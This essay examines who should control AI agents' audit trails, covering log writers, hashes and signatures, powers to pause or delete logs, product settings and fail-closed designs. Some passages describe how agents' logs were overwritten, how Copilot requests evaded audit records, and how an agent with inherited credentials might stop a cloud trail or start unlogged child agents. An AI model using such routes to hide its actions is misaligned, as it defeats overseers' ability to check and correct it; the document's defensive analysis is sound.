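# Should the principal directing an AI agent be able to switch off its audit trail?

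## What an AI agent's audit trail records, and who writes and keeps it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools, for example to read files, query databases, run commands or send email. The model only produces text, so a program called the harness gives it instructions, executes the tool calls it outputs, and returns the results. Most harnesses also keep some record of the run. An audit trail is a record of an agent's actions, approvals and results, kept so that another person can check them later.

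The person or company an agent works for often also runs the harness, and so controls the audit trail. This is convenient if they keep the trail for their own use, but awkward when its purpose is to check on them. Which purpose it serves depends on what it contains, which program writes it, whose machine holds it and who will want to read it.

### One email, from instruction to delivery

Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) uses a teaching example to show how many programs take part in a single action. A firm's agent is allowed to read and summarise one folder of documents and to email documents. The firm requires a signed-in person to approve each external email with an attachment before it goes out, and the approval must name the recipient and the file. On 4 March 2026 the agent sends such an email.

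Most agents work in much the same way internally. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the harness sends the model the user's instruction, the chat history, stored memory and a description of the available tools. The model returns a structured request, in this case a call to the email tool with a recipient and an attachment. The harness parses the request and runs the tool. In Zhao's firm, the message then goes through the mail gateway, a server that every external email must pass, to the recipient's mail server. The harness adds the tool's result to its list of messages and calls the model again, repeating the loop until the model returns a message that the document has been sent.

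Any of the programs on this path could write an entry, and each would see something different.

| Where | What an entry there can hold | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its own account of what it did and why | Whether that account is right |
| The harness | The instruction, the tool call with its arguments, the result that came back | What happened beyond the harness |
| The model provider | The requests the harness sent and the model's replies | Whether the email really went out |
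| The authorization server, which issues permissions | Who approved what, for which recipient and file, and when | Whether anyone used the permission |
| The mail gateway | The delivery, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment | What the user had asked for |
| The recipient's mail server | The arrival of the message | Nearly everything before that |

In Zhao's example, three of these logs are consistent. The authorization server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the agent's log has the call at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with a file fingerprint that matches the approved one. An auditor can conclude that this email followed the rule. Without the server's and gateway's logs, the auditor would have only a record written by the agent's own software to show that it had permission. This is why Zhao asks who wrote any given record and who could change it.

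When the model runs on another company's servers, that provider receives every request and produces every reply, and it may store both. In *Hearsay*, a study of the records that harnesses write, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrieved one provider's copies of 708 model calls and found them byte-for-byte identical to a log that their own test environment had kept outside the harness. A firm that runs a model on its own machines has no such provider copy.

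### Principals, callers, writers, custodians

The *principal* is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts and whose instructions it follows. The *caller* starts a run and sets its options; it may be the principal, someone acting for the principal, or another program. The *audited party* is anyone whose conduct the record is meant to check, which may include the principal as well as the agent. A *writer* creates entries in the record. A *custodian* stores them, and can therefore delete them or refuse to hand them over. The *auditor* reads them afterwards and reaches a verdict.

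Nothing prevents one party from holding several of these roles. The three logs in Zhao's example have different writers, but the identity team, the IT department and the agent's operator, who each supply one, all belong to the same firm. The logs are good evidence if the firm wants to know whether an employee followed the rule, but weaker evidence for a client who suspects the firm itself, because the same management controls all three. When a freelance programmer runs a coding agent on a laptop, the programmer is the principal, the caller and the custodian, and there may be no auditor.

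The word "principal" is also ambiguous. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents get permission to act, uses it for every party in the chain of authority, down to sub-agents and tools. Even among people and organisations, it could refer to at least two parties, the human user who makes the request and the operator, which is the organisation that configures and deploys the agent. A user may ask for something that the operator's policy forbids. An employee who uses a company's agent is acting for an employer, who may be able to switch off the log when the employee cannot. A customer who gives instructions to an airline's booking agent has no access to its logs, which the airline keeps. So "let the principal switch off the log" could refer to the user, the employer or the deploying company, and one could sensibly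 accept it for one of them and reject it for the others.

It can be hard to establish afterwards which human an agent was acting for. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They describe the remaining cases as an attribution gap, in which the agent had valid credentials and passed every formal check, but no record links the task to a person who authorised it.

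### Why a debugging log is not yet an audit trail

Programmers log what their software does mostly to find out why it broke. A debugging log is for the people who run the software, and they decide what it records, reduce the detail when there is too much to read, and delete it when the disk fills up. Normally nobody has grounds to object. An audit trail is for someone who was not there and may have no reason to trust the people who were. Often the same file serves both purposes, because a log that a developer set up for debugging becomes evidence when somebody complains.

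*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often conflate. Accountability is the goal, and it means an auditor can determine whether the system followed its policy and, if it did not, who was responsible. Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the examination of that evidence. Switching off a log undermines auditability. The agent may behave just as well as before, and an auditor can still investigate, but with less evidence.

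Their framework sets five requirements for an audit record. Suppose an agent has read customer files and emailed information it should not have disclosed. The auditor needs to know what the agent did (*action recoverability*), in what context (*lifecycle coverage*), whether a stated policy allowed it (*policy checkability*), which chain of user, agent and tools led to it (*responsibility attribution*), and whether anyone could have altered the record since (*evidence integrity*).

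A log that holds only the customer query and the sent email can leave out steps an auditor needs to see. The agent may have first tried to send a different email, run into a policy check, reworded the message and got a person's approval on the second attempt. Without a record of those steps, the auditor cannot tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent got around the rule.

One missing field can make a policy impossible to check. If a person must approve every external email, but the log has no field for approvals, no number of entries will show whether the agent followed the rule. Nian and colleagues give such cases their own verdict, *undecidable*, alongside *comply* and *violate*. They limit their framework to rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. This excludes many of the rules people care about, such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer".

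### A useful entry and a useless one

For action recoverability, Nian and colleagues use two measures. *Action coverage* is the share of relevant actions that left any trace in the record. *Record fidelity* is the average share of the necessary details that the record preserves, counting only the actions that left a trace. Here are two possible entries for the same database query:

```
USELESS
2026-03-04 10:01:52  tool=database  status=ok

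USEFUL
2026-03-04 10:01:52  run=4471  user=jlee  tool=database
query="SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE days_overdue > 90"
rows_returned=212  result_hash=7c1e...b4
policy_decision=allowed  rule=12  approval=not_required
```

A useless log entry and a useful one both count fully towards coverage. An auditor learns from the useless entry that the agent accessed the database, which could mean one address or the entire customer list. The useful entry records who asked, what the agent looked up and how much came back.

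Suppose an audit needs five details for each action: the time, the user, the query, the data returned and the policy decision. If an agent takes ten relevant actions and the log has an entry for each, but every entry holds only one of the five details, as the useless entry does, coverage is 1 and fidelity is 0.2. If the log has complete entries for four of the ten actions and no entries for the rest, coverage is 0.4 and fidelity is 1. An auditor who knows which details are necessary can judge fidelity by reading the log. Coverage is harder to judge because it depends on how many relevant actions actually took place, and the log has no entry for the ones it missed.

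Surapani and colleagues propose that a log record the task behind each action, the authorisation, the inputs and outputs, the chain of delegation and the policy decision. They also point out that such a detailed log is itself a valuable target, since it may contain personal data and details of access tokens. This is one reason to store a hash of the query's result, as the useful entry does, instead of the 212 names.

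### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and if the function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. But computing a hash requires no secret, so someone who alters a file can also compute a new hash for it. The original hash therefore helps reveal the change only if it is stored where that person cannot reach it.

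A message authentication code is a fingerprint that also depends on a secret key. People without the key cannot produce a valid code for an altered entry. But anyone who can check the code must hold the same key and could have produced the code themselves, so it does little to convince an outsider.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other, so that anyone can check a signature but only the signer can make one. A valid signature can convince a stranger that the holder of the private key signed that exact text, though the text may still be false.

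Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only storage (nobody can delete or reorder entries), entries linked by hashes, and signed entries. The top level need not be slow. Their group's own tool, Aegis, checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, hash-linked records. In a test they report, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

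### How agents store their logs in 2026

Few agents come near that level. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) surveyed 70 publicly available agent projects as they stood in March. It found that 40% had no trail of security events, 35% had only basic text logs, 20% had structured records with actors and timestamps, and 5% had tamper-evident records, in which later changes can be detected. Most of these projects are open source, and closed corporate systems may well do better.

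Most of the logs are ordinary files. Among the coding agents that Dai and colleagues ran, Aider saves its chat history as a text file in the project folder, Cline writes JSON files, and OpenCode uses a small database file. In all sixteen frameworks they audited, only the harness writes the log. Fourteen keep either no durable record or one that the harness rewrites or deletes in normal operation.

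The agent's own tools may also be able to change an ordinary log file. Pirch and colleagues note that operating systems can restrict a log file so that programs may add lines but not alter old ones, but they find that most agents use a simple JSON log that a malicious tool or skill (an add-on package of instructions, often from a third party) can overwrite. They tried to tamper with the logs of four popular agents. They failed with Nanobot but succeeded with OpenClaw, NemoClaw and IronClaw, even though IronClaw's developers had made security a primary design goal.

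Whoever configures the large companies' coding agents decides much of what is recorded and kept. According to Anthropic's *claude directory* page, Claude Code stores transcripts as plain text in the user's home directory, protected only by file permissions, and deletes most of them after 30 days by default. One setting stops it from writing transcripts at all, and a purge command removes existing ones. OpenAI's Codex can send a copy of each run's events, including tool approvals and results, to an outside collector, but this is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* guide. These defaults are sensible for a personal tool, since transcripts can contain passwords, and Anthropic suggests shorter retention for that reason. They are harder to defend when the transcript is the only evidence someone else will have.

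Many principals can already switch the record off, and there is little reason to stop them when nobody else has a legitimate claim to check the agent's work. The question is harder when a client, an employer, an injured stranger or a regulator with a legal right to the logs may later need to know what happened. In those cases, should the principal be able to stop the record without anyone else's consent while the agent keeps acting, even though the record exists partly to check the principal?

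## What it means to switch an audit trail off

A principal can keep an agent's actions out of the record in several ways, such as switching the log off, never turning it on, or letting it run and deleting the file afterwards. Suppose a firm's agent queried a customer database and emailed the results on 4 March, and an auditor asks about it in mid-June. What the auditor can find out depends on which of these methods somebody used.

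### Nine powers over a log

| Power | What its holder does | What the auditor can still learn in June |
|---|---|---|
| Never enabling | Runs the agent without a log from the start | Nothing from this log; other parties' logs may help |
| Pausing | Stops the log and restarts it later | Everything before and after the pause, and often when it began and ended |
| Filtering or sampling | Records only some kinds of event, or a random share of them | With a filter, everything about some kinds of event and nothing about others; with sampling, rough totals |
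| Redacting | Records each event without some of its contents | That the agent ran a query at 10:01, but perhaps not what it looked up |
| Shortening retention | Makes the system delete entries sooner | Recent entries, and the setting that removed the older ones |
| Deleting | Removes chosen entries or the whole file | The remaining entries, and a visible gap if entries carry numbers or linked hashes |
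| Altering | Rewrites entries | A false account, which the auditor may believe unless someone else holds a copy or a hash of the original |
| Destroying keys | Discards the key to an encrypted log | That a log exists, how large it is and perhaps its dates |
| Refusing access | Keeps the log but will not show it | That someone refused, and the full contents if a court later compels disclosure |

If someone leaves the log off, or pauses, filters or redacts it, the missing information never reaches the disk, so nobody can recover it from there. Deleting or altering the log, keeping it only briefly, or destroying its encryption keys removes recorded information, but a backup may still hold it. Refusing access leaves the log intact, and a court or regulator with the right powers can reverse the refusal.

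An administrator who pauses a log has to guess what it would have recorded, while someone who deletes an entry can read it first and remove only what would embarrass them. This is a reason to worry more about selective deletion, even if a pause loses more entries. This difference in knowledge shrinks when the person who pauses the log also decides what the agent does next.

An auditor should not assume that the last entry in an audit trail marks the moment when logging stopped. CloudTrail, the activity log of Amazon's cloud business AWS, lets a customer set up a "trail" that delivers events to the customer's own storage. According to AWS's *Turning off logging for a trail*, the existing files stay in storage after the customer stops the trail, and delayed events from before the stop may still arrive. AWS does not apply the customer's filters to these delayed events. If the customer restarts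 the trail and stops it again, a delayed event from the first pause can also arrive, because it happened before the most recent stop.

Customers often have honest reasons to filter a log. AWS's *Logging management events* reports that routine operations such as encrypting and decrypting make up more than 99% of the events from its key-management service, and a customer may not want to pay to store them. The customer can leave out that service entirely or record only operations that change something. The second option drops most of the events but still records the deletion of a key. One type of CloudTrail store can also filter by identity, so a customer could leave out a single agent while the log of everyone else's activity looked complete.

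Sampling suits performance measurement much better than accountability. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software, includes a sampler that records a fixed fraction of traces. A trace is the linked record of one request or run. In OpenTelemetry's example, a setting of 0.5 records half of all traces. At that setting, if an auditor needs five particular runs, the chance that all five are in the log is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%.

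Redaction is the easiest of these powers to defend. Agent Mesh, a framework for running groups of agents, never records tool arguments, prompts or model replies in its audit log, according to Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*. The log for the March query would contain the user, the agent, the tool and the duration, but no customer's name. This protects the customers but makes the record less complete.

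Shortening a log's retention period may leave a little time to object. When a Google Cloud customer shortens the period for a log bucket (a container for log entries), the expired entries become unreadable at once, but Google Cloud doesn't delete them for another seven days. Until then, the customer can restore them by extending the period again. A customer can also give up the power to shorten the period in advance by locking the bucket. After that, nobody can delete the bucket until every entry in it has reached the end of its retention period. The lock protects entries already in the bucket, but the customer can still change the rule that routes new entries there.

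The effect of destroying a key depends on what the key was for. An encrypted log is unreadable without its decryption key. If the log relies on message authentication codes, the entries stay readable without the secret key, but nobody can use the codes to check whether they were altered. Digital signatures can still be checked after the private key is destroyed, because checking them requires only the public key.

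### Settings, faults and side effects

A log can also miss events when nobody has used any of these powers. An auditor who finds a gap has to work out whether an authorized person changed a setting, something broke, or an ordinary request left no record as a side effect.

An authorised setting that switches off the audit trail is the easiest case to recognise if the software records the change. When an operator disables Agent Mesh's audit log, the program still enforces its access rules but discards the audit events. It also writes a line to its ordinary log saying that audit logging is off, so an auditor can tell that someone disabled the audit log deliberately and that it didn't stop because of a crash.

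Faults that stop an audit trail seldom leave a record where the auditor will look. Claude Code can export telemetry, a stream of events about its runs, to a collector that the company chooses, and it can use a small script to get the login details for that collector. Anthropic warns that if the script fails, the collector receives nothing from the session until the script works again. Someone who has only the collector's data cannot tell this failure from a developer disabling the export or doing no work that day. Whether the agent should keep working in the meantime is a separate question. HashiCorp's Vault, a store for passwords and keys, takes the strict approach and refuses requests that it cannot log.

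A software fault can also hide a change that someone was authorised to make. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August 2025 researchers found that Microsoft's tool for building agents did not record four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft had documented as logged, including switching off an agent's conversation logging. An editor could have opened an agent to anonymous users and disabled its conversation log, and the security team would have had no record of the changes or the conversations. Microsoft fixed all four by October. In later tests, two of the four kinds of change, including switching off conversation logging, were again recorded only some of the time or not at all. In March 2026 Microsoft told Datadog Security Labs that its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

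The best-documented side effect comes from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read and summarise a company's files. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, the researcher Zack Korman reports noticing in July 2025 that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that it had read it. He then found he could cause this deliberately by wording an ordinary request in a certain way. He first ran into the problem by chance while testing a different product, so other users had probably triggered it without noticing.

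Korman says Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical" on its scale, and scheduled the full fix for 17 August. It declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, and told him it had no plans to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* adds that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the logging errors at a security conference in August 2024, a year before the fix. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the audit record for a similar request made after the fix included the files Copilot had read.

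The accounts differ on what was missing. Korman calls the log empty, heise online describes an empty entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros describes an event without the file's name. If there was an entry without the file's name, action coverage was intact but record fidelity had failed. In either case, an auditor searching for everyone who had opened a particular file would have missed the access.

Korman did this without touching the audit log's settings, so he needed no rights over the log. A rule about who may switch it off would not have stopped him. An auditor also cannot tell from such a gap whether the user meant to cause it, because an employee hiding a theft would leave the same record as one who happened to phrase a request that way.

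### When the caller's off switch is also the agent's

Many agents run with their caller's rights, which is called inherited permission. Copilot can reach only the information its signed-in user can reach, according to Office 365 for IT Pros, and in Agent Mesh the caller's permissions determine which tools the agent may use. This limit is usually sensible, because it stops a trainee's agent from reading the board's papers. But when the caller is an administrator, the agent may inherit an administrator's powers, including those over the log.

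Suppose an engineer who has permission to stop a CloudTrail trail starts a coding agent in a terminal that is signed in to AWS. The agent can run the command that stops the trail, and AWS will accept it because the engineer's credentials are valid. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, the engineer might ask the agent to reduce the cloud bill, and the agent might stop the trail because logging is one of the charges.

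If a caller can switch off the audit trail, the agent can too, but only if it acts with the caller's credentials and has a tool that can do it. An assistant that can only read and summarise files cannot change an audit setting, even for an administrator. A coding agent with a command line can do nearly everything its user can. If the log is an ordinary file on the user's laptop, the agent can delete it and needs no special command to switch it off.

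The engineer can give the agent separate credentials for its own account, with access to the servers it works on but no rights over logging, so that the agent cannot stop the trail but the engineer still can. Google Cloud has opened all its services to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools, and it offers "deny policies" that let customers forbid chosen operations. These measures help little if the agent runs on the engineer's laptop under the engineer's user account, where it may find the engineer's saved credentials in a file.

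A company can also prevent the caller from switching off the trail. AWS lets a company with many accounts create one trail for all of them. Users in the member accounts can see this trail but cannot stop it, delete it or change what it records, according to AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization*. If the engineer works in a member account, an agent that inherits all the engineer's rights cannot stop the trail either. The rules of NIST, the US standards agency, similarly let only a subset of privileged users manage audit logging. The company's management account, or an administrator it appoints, can still stop the AWS trail, and by default only the management account can open its files. This arrangement protects well against an engineer or an engineer's agent, but gives much weaker protection to a client who distrusts the company.

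### Who can disable what in four products

In Solace's Agent Mesh, the audit log is on by default, and the operator can disable it for individual components with one line of configuration. The operator can override that line with an environment variable, a setting passed to the program at startup. The framework does not store audit entries itself or seal them with hashes. Solace leaves retention, protection against changes and access control to the system where the operator sends the entries. An operator that is also the audited party therefore holds every power in the table above.

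Claude Code exports no telemetry until someone configures it. The settings file in a code repository cannot turn the export on or redirect it, but it can turn parts of it off, unless an administrator or whoever starts the program has already set that value. Anthropic is presumably guarding against a malicious repository that sends a developer's work to a stranger. The rule suits that purpose, but an employer who relies on the export as an audit trail would want the opposite rule. Administrators can lock the export settings, but if they lock only the destination, any developer can still switch the export off.

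The two cloud platforms each keep a record that the customer cannot stop. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a 90-day record of "management events", which are mostly changes to a customer's resources and settings. Customers cannot alter this record, and stopping a trail does not affect it. AWS counts setting up logging as a management event, so the record should show that someone stopped the trail. But an event from 4 March drops out on 2 June, before the auditor asks in mid-June.

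Google Cloud retains its equivalent for longer. The *Cloud Audit Logs overview* lists two types of log that customers cannot disable: Admin Activity logs, which cover changes that users make to settings and permissions, and System Event logs, which cover changes made by Google's own systems. Google Cloud stores both for 400 days, and customers cannot shorten that period. Customers also cannot stop Google from generating Policy Denied logs, which cover refused requests, but they can filter these out before storage, so an auditor would have no Policy Denied logs to read.

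| Product | What a customer can switch off | What a customer cannot switch off | Who holds the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Mesh | The whole audit log, one component at a time | Nothing | The operator |
| Claude Code telemetry | Each type of exported data | Nothing, unless an administrator locks it | The developer or the repository; the administrator, if the setting is locked |
| AWS CloudTrail | Any trail | 90 days of management events | Administrators of the account; for a company-wide trail, the management account or its delegate |
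| Google Cloud | Data Access logs for most services, and storage of Policy Denied logs | Admin Activity and System Event logs, for 400 days | Administrators of the project |

The protected records often omit the agent actions an auditor needs to see. The agent in the example read customer data, and both platforms treat reading data differently from changing settings. A CloudTrail trail includes these "data events" only if the customer requests and pays for them, and the 90-day record never includes them. Google's Data Access logs are off by default for every service except its BigQuery database. They are also off by default when agents use Google's MCP servers because, as Google Cloud explains, the logs can be quite large. In June, an auditor could probably learn from Google's protected log who had given the agent access to the data, but would need a Data Access log, which the customer may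 never have switched on, to learn what the agent then read.

### Three borderline cases

**A user opens a temporary chat.** Suppose an assistant offers chats that do not appear in the user's history. Whether opening one switches off an audit trail depends on who relies on that history. If it is only for the user's convenience, nobody else loses anything. If the user's employer relies on it to check what employees do with the assistant, the user has paused the employer's log, probably without realising. A product can avoid this by keeping the employer's log separate from the user's history. For Copilot, Microsoft ties audit logging to the organisation's auditing setting, which individual users do not normally control. If the agent sends an email during a temporary chat, the firm's mail gateway will still log the delivery.

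**An administrator lowers the log level.** Programs commonly label each log entry by importance, from DEBUG for fine detail through INFO and WARN to ERROR, and an administrator can discard everything below a chosen label. In Agent Mesh, audit entries go into the same stream as all other messages and have no separate threshold. A refused tool request is labelled WARN, a successful tool call INFO, and a granted permission DEBUG. If the administrator discards everything below WARN to save disk space, the auditor will find the attempts that the system blocked or that failed, but not those that succeeded, such as the query on 4 March.

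The administrator was authorised to change this setting but may not have intended its effect on the audit trail. Agent Mesh numbers its audit entries in sequence, so if the counter also advances for discarded entries, an auditor could at least work out how many are missing. Giving audit entries their own threshold would be safer, because an administrator would have to change it deliberately.

**A parent agent starts a child agent with logging disabled.** Agents often hand part of a task to another agent, which makes the parent the child's caller. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, tracing is on by default. The developer can disable it entirely, and the toolkit's code on GitHub also has a switch to disable it for a single run. If the developer wrote that switch into the program, a person made the choice and can be held responsible for it. But if the parent can write and run code that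 starts the child, the parent's model may have chosen the option, and perhaps no person ever saw it.

A child can also go unrecorded because of a default. OpenTelemetry's *otel_sampler_parent_based*, a component that selects which traces to record, leaves out a child whose parent is not in the sample unless someone configures it otherwise. In Claude Code, the steps of a built-in child agent appear under the parent's trace, but a separate program that the agent starts from the command line does not receive the parent's export settings, so it may send nothing even if nobody meant to disable its log.

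A complete log of the parent would show the auditor when the child started, what the parent asked it to do and what it returned, but not what it did in between. The database's own log might contain the child's query, but without a link to the task or the person behind it. Starting an unlogged child should therefore require the same authority as switching off the parent's log. Otherwise a principal who is not allowed to disable the log could have the parent pass the sensitive part of the job to an unlogged child.

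## Whether the agent should stop when logging fails

Disks fill up, networks drop and login scripts break, so an agent will eventually have work to do while its log is unavailable. A *fail-open* agent keeps acting when the harness cannot log its actions, while a *fail-closed* agent must wait until logging works again. A fail-open agent's actions can go unrecorded even if nobody changes a logging setting, and a person who knows how to break the log can cause this deliberately.

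### What counts as logged

Both definitions depend on when an entry counts as logged. A harness can count an entry as logged once the operating system has received it, once the disk has stored it, or once another machine has confirmed receipt. Operating systems often hold new data in memory before writing it to disk, so a power cut can erase an entry that the harness had counted as logged. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness that logs every tool call with side effects before running it, but counts an entry as written as soon as the operating system has it.

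Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested Oathpost, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and decides whether each call may run. Oathpost stores every decision in a database before it answers, and if it cannot store the decision, it does not give one. Shaw crashed, froze or slowed down the parts that Oathpost depends on, then compared the answers that clients had received with the database and found that it contained all 125,112 decisions.

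Shaw then changed one setting so that the database confirmed each entry slightly before it reached the disk instead of after, and crashed the database in five more runs. Seven decisions that clients had already received were missing from the database, at least one in every run. Shaw built both the product and the test and ran everything on one laptop, so the 125,112 successes need independent confirmation. The seven losses are less surprising, since the database's manual warns against this setting when a program will act on the confirmation.

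A product can also be fail-closed about permissions and fail-open about logs. Shaw cites an authorisation layer for agents that blocks a call when it cannot reach a decision, but writes the audit record only after returning the decision. A buyer who sees "fail-closed" in a product description should ask which failure it refers to.

### Designs between stopping and carrying on

| Design | What the agent does when the main log fails | What the auditor may lose |
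|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | Carries on | Every action during the outage |
| Fail-open with a gap marker | Notes on its own disk that an unlogged action is about to run, then carries on | Most details of those actions |
| Local buffer | Saves full entries on its own disk and sends them later | Whatever someone deletes or alters before then |
| Backup log | Writes to another log | Everything while both are down, and some detail if the backup records less |
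| Read-only operation | Reads, but changes nothing | What the agent read |
| Stopping irreversible actions | Edits drafts, but sends no email | The reversible actions |
| Fail-closed | Waits | Nothing, but the work stops |

In fail-open mode, Oathpost forces a gap marker to disk before the tool call proceeds. When Shaw crashed the database or Oathpost itself while an agent's client was making calls, 103 fail-open calls ran without a recorded decision. Every one left a marker, so an auditor would at least know how many there were.

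A local buffer only postpones the choice between stopping and carrying on, because it can fill up. Shaw notes that Open Policy Agent, a program many companies use to check requests against rules, keeps its decision logs in memory and drops the oldest when the buffer is full. Buffered entries also stay on the agent's machine until the harness sends them. That is harmless if the auditor trusts whoever controls the machine, but many audits examine that person's conduct.

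Restricting the agent to read-only operation when logging fails would have let the customer-database query of 4 March run unrecorded. This design only suits agents that have no access to confidential data.

Stopping irreversible actions requires someone to sort the agent's tools in advance by whether their actions can be reversed. An email tool is easy to classify, but a command line is harder because an agent can use it to list files or to delete them. Shaw describes a logging system called Tracekit that makes this distinction by class of tool. While its signing service is unreachable, Tracekit blocks some classes, lets others run, and later writes a signed record of the gap.

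### The four steps of a fail-closed action

Suppose the firm's agent is about to email a document to a client. A fail-closed harness first logs the intended action, including the recipient and the file. It calls the email tool only after the log confirms that the entry is stored, and then it logs the result. Databases have long used a similar order, called write-ahead logging. *LogAct* (2026) explains that a database logs a description of each transaction before it changes the stored data, so that it can recover after a crash.

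The harness can crash between any two of these steps:

| When the harness crashes | What the log contains | Whether the email went out |
|---|---|---|
| Before it records the intent | Nothing | No |
| After it records the intent, before the log confirms storage | Perhaps the intent | No |
| After the confirmation, before it calls the tool | The intent | No |
| After the tool sends the email, before it records the result | The intent | Yes |
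| After it records the result | The intent and the result | Yes |

An intent without a result can therefore mean that the client has the document or that the agent never sent it. Retrying could send the email twice, while moving on could mean the client never gets it. The harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* either gives the model a stand-in result that reads "outcome unknown, check before repeating" or pauses the chat until a person has resolved the question.

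Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how much such checking helps. Xu crashed an agent's software just after a tool call had taken effect but before the software recorded that it was complete. The full version then checked the target system to see whether the action had taken place, and this resolved all 100 cases. With the check disabled, all 100 outcomes stayed unclear, even though the software had recorded each intended action. Simpler versions, which kept no lasting record of intended actions, repeated the action in 117 of 200 tests. The full version, which gave each action an identifier that the target used to recognise duplicates, repeated none. Both remedies work only if the target system supports them. A mail gateway's log can show whether an email was sent, but many other systems offer nothing comparable.

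Because of the order of the steps, a fail-closed log errs by listing too much. In Shaw's tests, the database held decisions on 287 requests whose clients never received an answer. Another 4,548 answers arrived after the client's two-second limit, when a fail-closed client would have given up. An auditor who counted every recorded permission as an action would overstate what the agent did. This error is better than omitting an action, because the auditor can investigate an entry.

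Stopping cannot help if the log fails at the last step, because the email has already been sent. Xu also made the software's evidence files fail after the action. The software would not mark an action as complete without this evidence, and 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The harness can still refuse the next action, but it has only a record of what the agent intended for this one. It can reduce the risk of losing the result by reserving space for it before acting.

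### HashiCorp's Vault, a strict log with an off switch

Vault is a mature example of a fail-closed design. An agent that needs a database password might request it from Vault, which logs both the request and the response. Vault writes its log to "audit devices", which can be files, the operating system's log service or network connections. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, Vault tries to write to every enabled device but completes a request only if at least one of them records it. An auditor may therefore have to combine several logs to get a complete one. A few types of request, such as health checks and the command that seals the store, bypass the audit log.

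If one device returns an error, Vault can rely on a second. But a second device does not help if a write to the first never finishes, because Vault waits for that write and requests hang even though the second device works.

HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* lists several causes of blocked devices, including a full disk, a log collector that has stopped listening and an entry too long for the system log. To unblock a log file, operators have to free disk space. They cannot add another device instead, because adding one is itself a request that Vault cannot complete.

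A slow audit device can also cause trouble. In 2025 a user called Mike described this on HashiCorp's forum, in *Vault become slow/unresponsive when one of 2 audit devices is getting slow*. His company's Vault wrote its audit logs to a local file with plenty of space and to a security monitoring system over the network. When the network connection began to time out, Vault kept running, but so slowly that the company's monitoring could no longer collect its performance data.

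Mike was thinking of switching the connection to UDP, a network protocol that doesn't wait for the other side to confirm receipt. According to HashiCorp's *Socket audit device*, any number of entries sent over UDP can disappear without warning while the requests succeed. Even the stricter TCP can lose a single entry when the connection breaks. Mike found UDP acceptable because he had the local copy, which was probably enough for finding faults. But the remote copy would then be fail-open, and an auditor needs that copy if the local administrators are under suspicion.

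This strictness applies only while an audit device is enabled. A new Vault server starts with auditing off. An operator whose access token has the "sudo" capability can later disable a device with one command, according to HashiCorp's */sys/audit*. Vault immediately stops writing to that device and leaves its existing entries unchanged. If it was the only device, Vault continues serving requests without an audit log.

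Disabling a device also makes the old log slightly less useful. Vault stores most sensitive values as keyed hashes, and an auditor can ask it to hash a known value and look for a match. After someone disables the device, Vault can no longer do this for the old entries, even if the operator enables the device again in the same place. If someone disabled the device between March and June, an auditor in June could not use this method to check whether a stolen password appears in the March entries.

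HashiCorp's *Best practices for audit logging* recommends an alert for any change to the audit configuration. OpenBao, an open-source offshoot of Vault, goes further by letting the server's configuration file control the audit devices. OpenBao's *Declarative Audit Device Configuration* explains that administrators who could create audit devices by command could also use them to write to arbitrary files on the server, which only the people who run the server should be able to do. This prevents one group of administrators from switching off the audit trail, but according to OpenBao's *Declarative Audit Devices*, anyone who deletes a device's lines from the file still removes the device when the server next reloads the file.

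A fail-closed rule therefore does not settle who may switch logging off. It may even make switching it off more tempting, because an operator who has been through one outage has a reason to disable logging before the next.

### What NIST and Windows leave to the organisation

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* covers audit logging failures in a control called AU-5. An organisation that adopts AU-5 must send an alert when logging fails and take additional actions, but it chooses who is alerted, how quickly, and what the actions are. NIST's examples of actions include shutting the system down, overwriting the oldest records and ceasing to generate records. The organisation may also decide to do nothing beyond the alert, so an agent can comply whether it stops or keeps running when logging fails.

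Two optional enhancements are stricter. Enhancement 4 requires a full shutdown, partial shutdown or reduced mode of operation when logging fails, unless the organisation has another way to log. The organisation chooses which of the three applies and which failures trigger it. Enhancement 5 requires a backup log, which may record less than the main log because it might only run briefly.

CSF Tools' *AU-5* lists neither enhancement in any of NIST's control baselines, which cover systems of low, moderate and high impact. But the high baseline adds a warning when storage runs low and real-time alerts for failures that the organisation selects. So an organisation could run an agent on a high-impact system, let it keep running while logging is down, and still meet AU-5 as long as the right people were alerted in time.

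A US defence guide for Microsoft's SQL Server database is more specific about who decides (STIG Viewer, 2025). The database should shut down at once unless the need to keep it running outweighs the need for a complete audit trail. The application's owner makes that judgement, but an authorising official has to agree. The same arrangement would suit agents, because the principal knows what an outage would disrupt but may also benefit from a gap in the record.

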